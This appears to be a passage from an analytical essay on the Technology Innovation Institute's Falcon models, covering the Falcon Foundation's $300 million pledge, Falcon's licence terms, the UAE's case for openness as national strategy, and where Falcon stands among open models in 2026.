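Some developers now do the kind of testing that TII left out. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned them for harmful purposes to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. OpenAI reported that they stayed below its thresholds for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This testing comes close to measuring marginal risk before release, but it isn't yet standard practice. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes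 safety standards across the industry as uneven.

The case for openness has changed less. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral, signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Like Johnson, they argued that many people examining a model will find its weaknesses and improve it. They added that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They were more candid than Johnson about the drawbacks, conceding that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

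The point about defenders is good, especially for organisations that cannot send sensitive data to an outside company. But the signatories offered no measurements, and many of them sell chips, cloud services or software that benefit from free models. They also relied on the success of open source software, but fixes to software are easier to combine and pass on than fixes to model weights.

Z.AI wrote the 2026 risk framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. In it, Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should set stricter limits before release than developers of closed models, because they will have so little control afterwards. This position is more surprising because Z.AI also has a commercial interest in openness. The stricter limits would apply only to models whose dangerous capabilities approach the current frontier, so a new model as capable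 as Falcon 40B would be exempt today.

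## The Falcon Foundation of 2024: openness as a national strategy

Three months before Johnson left TII, the institute set up the Falcon Foundation, a non-profit to promote open models. It presented the foundation on 13 February 2024 at the World Governments Summit in Dubai and pledged $300 million for its projects. According to the launch announcement (Technology Innovation Institute, 2024), the foundation would start with Falcon and bring together developers, universities and companies to adapt the models to particular industries. It would also offer computing resources, give contributors a say in decisions and establish "transparent governance models". In the announcement, which is unsigned, TII also promised less dependence on outside vendors.

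Johnson said TII was committed to transparency and collaboration. He said that "we set new standards for openness" by extending "the UAE's collaborative spirit" to AI, and he encouraged everyone who supports open source to join. The business news site Verdict (2024) repeated the statement without testing it. The claim about new standards is bolder than anything he had said about openness in 2023, and it can be checked against TII's licences.

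### What became of the $300 million

The $300 million pledge was large compared with the cost of training a model. Falcon 180B took about 15 times as much computation as Falcon 40B, or about 8.3 million chip-hours if the chips ran at the same speed. At 2023 cloud prices of $2 to $4 per chip-hour, that would cost $17 million to $33 million, so the pledge would pay for at least nine such training runs.

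How much of the money TII has paid out is unknown. TII did not say over what period it would pay, and it does not appear to have published accounts or lists of grants and members. GFCC's *Newly launched Falcon Foundation wants to boost the development of open-source AI* gives the fullest description of the foundation's work. GFCC is a federation of competitiveness councils, and TII is a member. The article describes a scheme that gives university "ambassadors" money and computing power for research with Falcon, and a consortium in which members work on shared problems. One project, with unnamed universities in the United States, Canada and China, was to use Falcon in DNA sequencing and in predicting health risks.

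The ambassador scheme got at least as far as a call for proposals. TII offered computing power for projects of three to nine months, but it called the scheme "a TII initiative" and named no recipients. In November 2024, TII held an Open Source AI Summit in Abu Dhabi, with speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Cody Combs's *In Abu Dhabi, proponents of open-source AI development make their case* credited TII with organising the summit and did not mention the foundation. In 2026, Fast Company Middle East's *The UAE's big bet on openness is paying off* still cited the pledge but did not mention anything the money had bought.

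The foundation may have done more than it has announced. But TII could have run both the scheme and the summit without the foundation, and the 2023 call for proposals had already ended with no named winners.

### Who made the national argument

Al Bannai made most of the case for openness as a national strategy. A TIME feature of March 2024, carried by the digital magazine service Readly (2024), described 25 computer scientists preparing a model for training on 4,000 chips, at a cost of several million dollars. Al Bannai then decided to release it free of charge. He reasoned that if the model was as good as the team believed, the boost to the UAE's reputation would be enough of a return for the government. Johnson was therefore apparently defending Al Bannai's decision in public.

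A later TIME profile added a second motive, attracting talent, and judged that the plan had worked. Al Bannai told the magazine that two years earlier, not many people would have placed the UAE "on the map of AI". When TII released its next model, Falcon 2, in May 2024, a senior official again talked about standing, saying the model proved that the emirate was a "serious player", according to Gulf News' *UAE-based TII releases new Falcon AI model to challenge Meta, OpenAI*.

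A free download probably served this purpose better than a product for sale. Few people abroad had reason to trust a new laboratory's claims, but sceptics could use the weights to check them. The evidence on talent is weaker. Hacid told Analytics India Magazine in 2024 that getting the right people "will always be a challenge".

Al Bannai also argued at the launch of Falcon 180B that AI's potential impact on humanity "should not be controlled by a select few", according to CXO Insight Middle East's *Technology Innovation Institute Introduces Falcon 180B* (2023). He later told TIME that countries need an open alternative to the "proprietary AI from the large players". At the 2024 summit, Hacid told Combs that users of closed systems do not know where their data goes and cannot adapt the system to their own problems. His second complaint is too strong, since some developers of closed models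 let customers fine-tune them.

Al Bannai still wanted to keep some models closed. He told TIME that the UAE had an advantage because it was willing to use private data, such as hospital records, to train future proprietary models for governments and companies. "The real jewel is in the private data," he said. The country would then earn money from its closed models and use the free ones to build its reputation.

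Open weights did not make Abu Dhabi independent of the United States either. TII trained Falcon on American chips in Amazon's cloud. In May 2024 NDTV reported that US officials had issued an ultimatum the year before over the UAE's investments in AI, demanding a choice between American and Chinese technology. G42, another Emirati AI company, had since removed its Chinese hardware.

Johnson contributed little to this argument, and his tone was friendly. He praised the UAE's collaborative spirit and its standing as a research hub. In his June 2023 article for The Times of Israel, he named two rivals that developers could download, Meta's LLaMA and StableLM, a model from the British company Stability AI. He did not mention OpenAI or Google. Al Bannai and Hacid argued against closed American laboratories, but Johnson does not appear to have done so in public.

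A later quotation would give Johnson a larger share, but it is poor evidence of what he thought. Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond* quotes him, as TII's chief executive, saying that Abu Dhabi had focused from the outset on AI research that is "safe, transparent and sovereign by design". The article links to news from the Dubai Airshow of November 2025, so it probably appeared between that month and early 2026, about a year and a half or more after Aaraj succeeded him. It also presents the foundation as a new step and repeats Al Bannai's statement from the 2024 launch almost word for word. Perhaps the writer used old TII material, or someone mistakenly attributed a newer text to Johnson.

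### Testing "new standards for openness"

When Johnson made his claim, TII's most powerful model was less open than the one before it. Falcon 40B had an Apache 2.0 licence, but TII released Falcon 180B in September 2023 under its own licence, which was based on Apache 2.0 with several changes.

Users of Falcon 180B must obey TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023). It forbids breaking any applicable law, exploiting or harming minors or other living beings, spreading verifiable falsehoods to harm people, and defaming, disparaging or harassing others. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, must bind the next user to the same rules. TII can update the policy, and users must check its website for changes. They must also credit TII prominently in any public statement about a model they derive from Falcon.

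The strictest condition concerned hosting. TII's *Frequently Asked Questions* said that companies could build Falcon 180B into their products and run their own copy on rented machines. But they needed a separate licence to sell shared access to the model through an API, which lets customers' programs send it requests. TII dropped this condition in the *Falcon 2 11B TII License Version 1.0* (2024), shortly before Johnson left. It kept the other conditions and repeated them in a general licence that December.

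| Condition | Falcon 40B (Apache 2.0) | Falcon 180B (September 2023) | Falcon 2 (May 2024) and the December 2024 licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty | None | None, except on terms TII sets for hosting | None |
| Limits on use | None | TII's policy, which it can change | TII's policy, which it can change |
| Credit to TII | Keep existing notices | Also in public statements about derived models | Also in public statements about derived models |
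| Selling shared access | Allowed | Only with TII's permission | Allowed |

Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023), by Alek Tarkowski, concluded that the limits on use and on hosting each broke the accepted definition of open source. Tarkowski had some sympathy for limits on use, as a way to balance sharing against risk, but considered the hosting clause anti-competitive. Amazon already offered Falcon 180B to its cloud customers, and he suggested that the clause protected its partnership with TII, though he acknowledged that there was no public information about the partnership. Another possible explanation is that the clause protected AI71, a company ATRC launched two months after the release, by keeping competitors out of part of its business.

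Developers also complained about the change in a Hugging Face discussion, *Falcon 40B license vs 180B*. One called it sad that the new model was not open source. Another thought the model was useless for anything but hobby projects and needed too much hardware for those. TII's ability to change its policy on permitted uses also drew criticism. This is a problem for businesses, because a use that TII permits today might break the rules next year.

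Limits on use fit Johnson's emphasis on responsibility, and a developer can reasonably accept less openness in return for legal means to act against misuse. But it is harder to call the result a new standard for openness.

TII's own definitions also count against the claim. Its licences define the "source" form of a work as the preferred form for making changes, including training datasets and software code. They class a trained model as "object" form, and specify that TII first released Falcon 180B "in Object form only". TII called the model "open access", but the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement described it as "open-source".

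The later models are no closer to full openness. In September 2025 the European Open Source AI Index's *Falcon* entry assessed the largest model of the Falcon-H1 series, which TII had released that May. The index found that TII had provided the weights, a detailed model card and a technical paper, but no training code and only a small sample of the training data. It did not consider the licence open. The index based its assessment of the data partly on an older description of the Falcon models, so its findings on code and licence are more reliable.

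EleutherAI had published weights, data and code before TII released any Falcon model, so Johnson's claim is wrong about the models themselves. He may have been thinking of the foundation's governance. It would have been unusual for a state laboratory to give outsiders a real vote on its best-known model, but TII does not appear to have published rules for one.

### Foreign governments, Linux and soft power

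The most ambitious comparison came in the week of the launch, when Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?* likened the plan to the Linux Foundation, which supports the freely available Linux operating system. It argued that technical standards often win because of the community around them, as VHS video cassettes did against Betamax. Falcon had Abu Dhabi's money, a government that could be its first large customer, and good access to other governments. It would still need leading technology, a market of products built on it, and the backing of large technology companies.

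Linux also depends on engineers paid by many companies, whereas the Falcon Foundation named only TII as a funder at its launch.

Serbia and the Brazilian state of São Paulo signed memoranda of understanding on Falcon at the same summit. TIME later reported that both, along with Uzbekistan, had made deals to use the UAE's models. A memorandum usually records an intention, and neither outlet described a system that any of these governments had built. Official use is easier to find in the UAE, where Abu Dhabi's government services platform, TAMM, adopted Falcon and, according to TIME, the health system was introducing a version. Neither use required a public release, since the government already owned the model.

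Hacid told Analytics India Magazine in 2024 that "you need a lot of funding to sustain open source" and that not everyone would be able to do it. He gave the French start-up Mistral as an example of a company that had turned away from openness, although Mistral had just released another large model with open weights. This is a good argument for state funding, because a government that wants prestige can pay for models that earn nothing. But state funding also makes the releases depend on the government's continued interest. GFCC reported that Hacid foresaw possible political pressure to close Falcon and trusted the community to resist it. The community could not make TII publish new weights, though it could keep those already released.

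Later coverage treated Falcon as a tool of foreign policy. Rest of World's *The UAE is giving away its advanced AI* described the country as turning oil profits into "digital influence" and as a possible go-between in a technology world split between the United States and China. The article presented Falcon as free of restrictions, yet Hacid told the same reporter that users must credit TII and follow ethical and legal standards, and that TII could change the terms. Fast Company Middle East called open AI "a tool of soft power" and reported that the strategy was working. Much of its evidence came from Hacid and from an executive at another Abu Dhabi developer, the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), and its most concrete figures were about a hackathon for IFM's K2 Think model, not Falcon.

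### Falcon's position in 2026

Falcon no longer leads the open models. The strongest are Chinese, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. In 2024, Al Bannai told TIME that he was working on a larger model to compete with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while Hacid said the question had become how small a model could be. TII's recent work fits Hacid's description better. In January, Technology Innovation Institute's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026) presented a model with seven billion parameters and another for Arabic.

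In October TII added three specialised models, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). One transcribes speech and another reads Arabic text in images. The third, Falcon-Emirati, has seven billion parameters and is designed for the Emirati dialect. It scored 84.83 percent on a test of that dialect, above every open Arabic or multilingual model in the comparison.

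Al Bayan wrote that people would use Falcon-Emirati through TII's own chat service, and did not mention a download. Aaraj talked about sovereign AI, and Al Bannai said that having such capabilities in the UAE left the country free to set its own priorities. TII had given much the same reasons in March 2023, when it still called Falcon proprietary.

IFM now has a better claim than TII to have set a standard for openness. In September 2026 it released K2 Horizon, a family of six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. According to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), IFM published the weights, training data and code, along with copies of the models from intermediate stages of training. Its founder, Eric Xing, said the aim was to show what "a truly open model release" can look like. Researchers can use these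 materials to retrace how the models developed and reproduce the results, which they cannot do for Falcon without TII's full training data and code.
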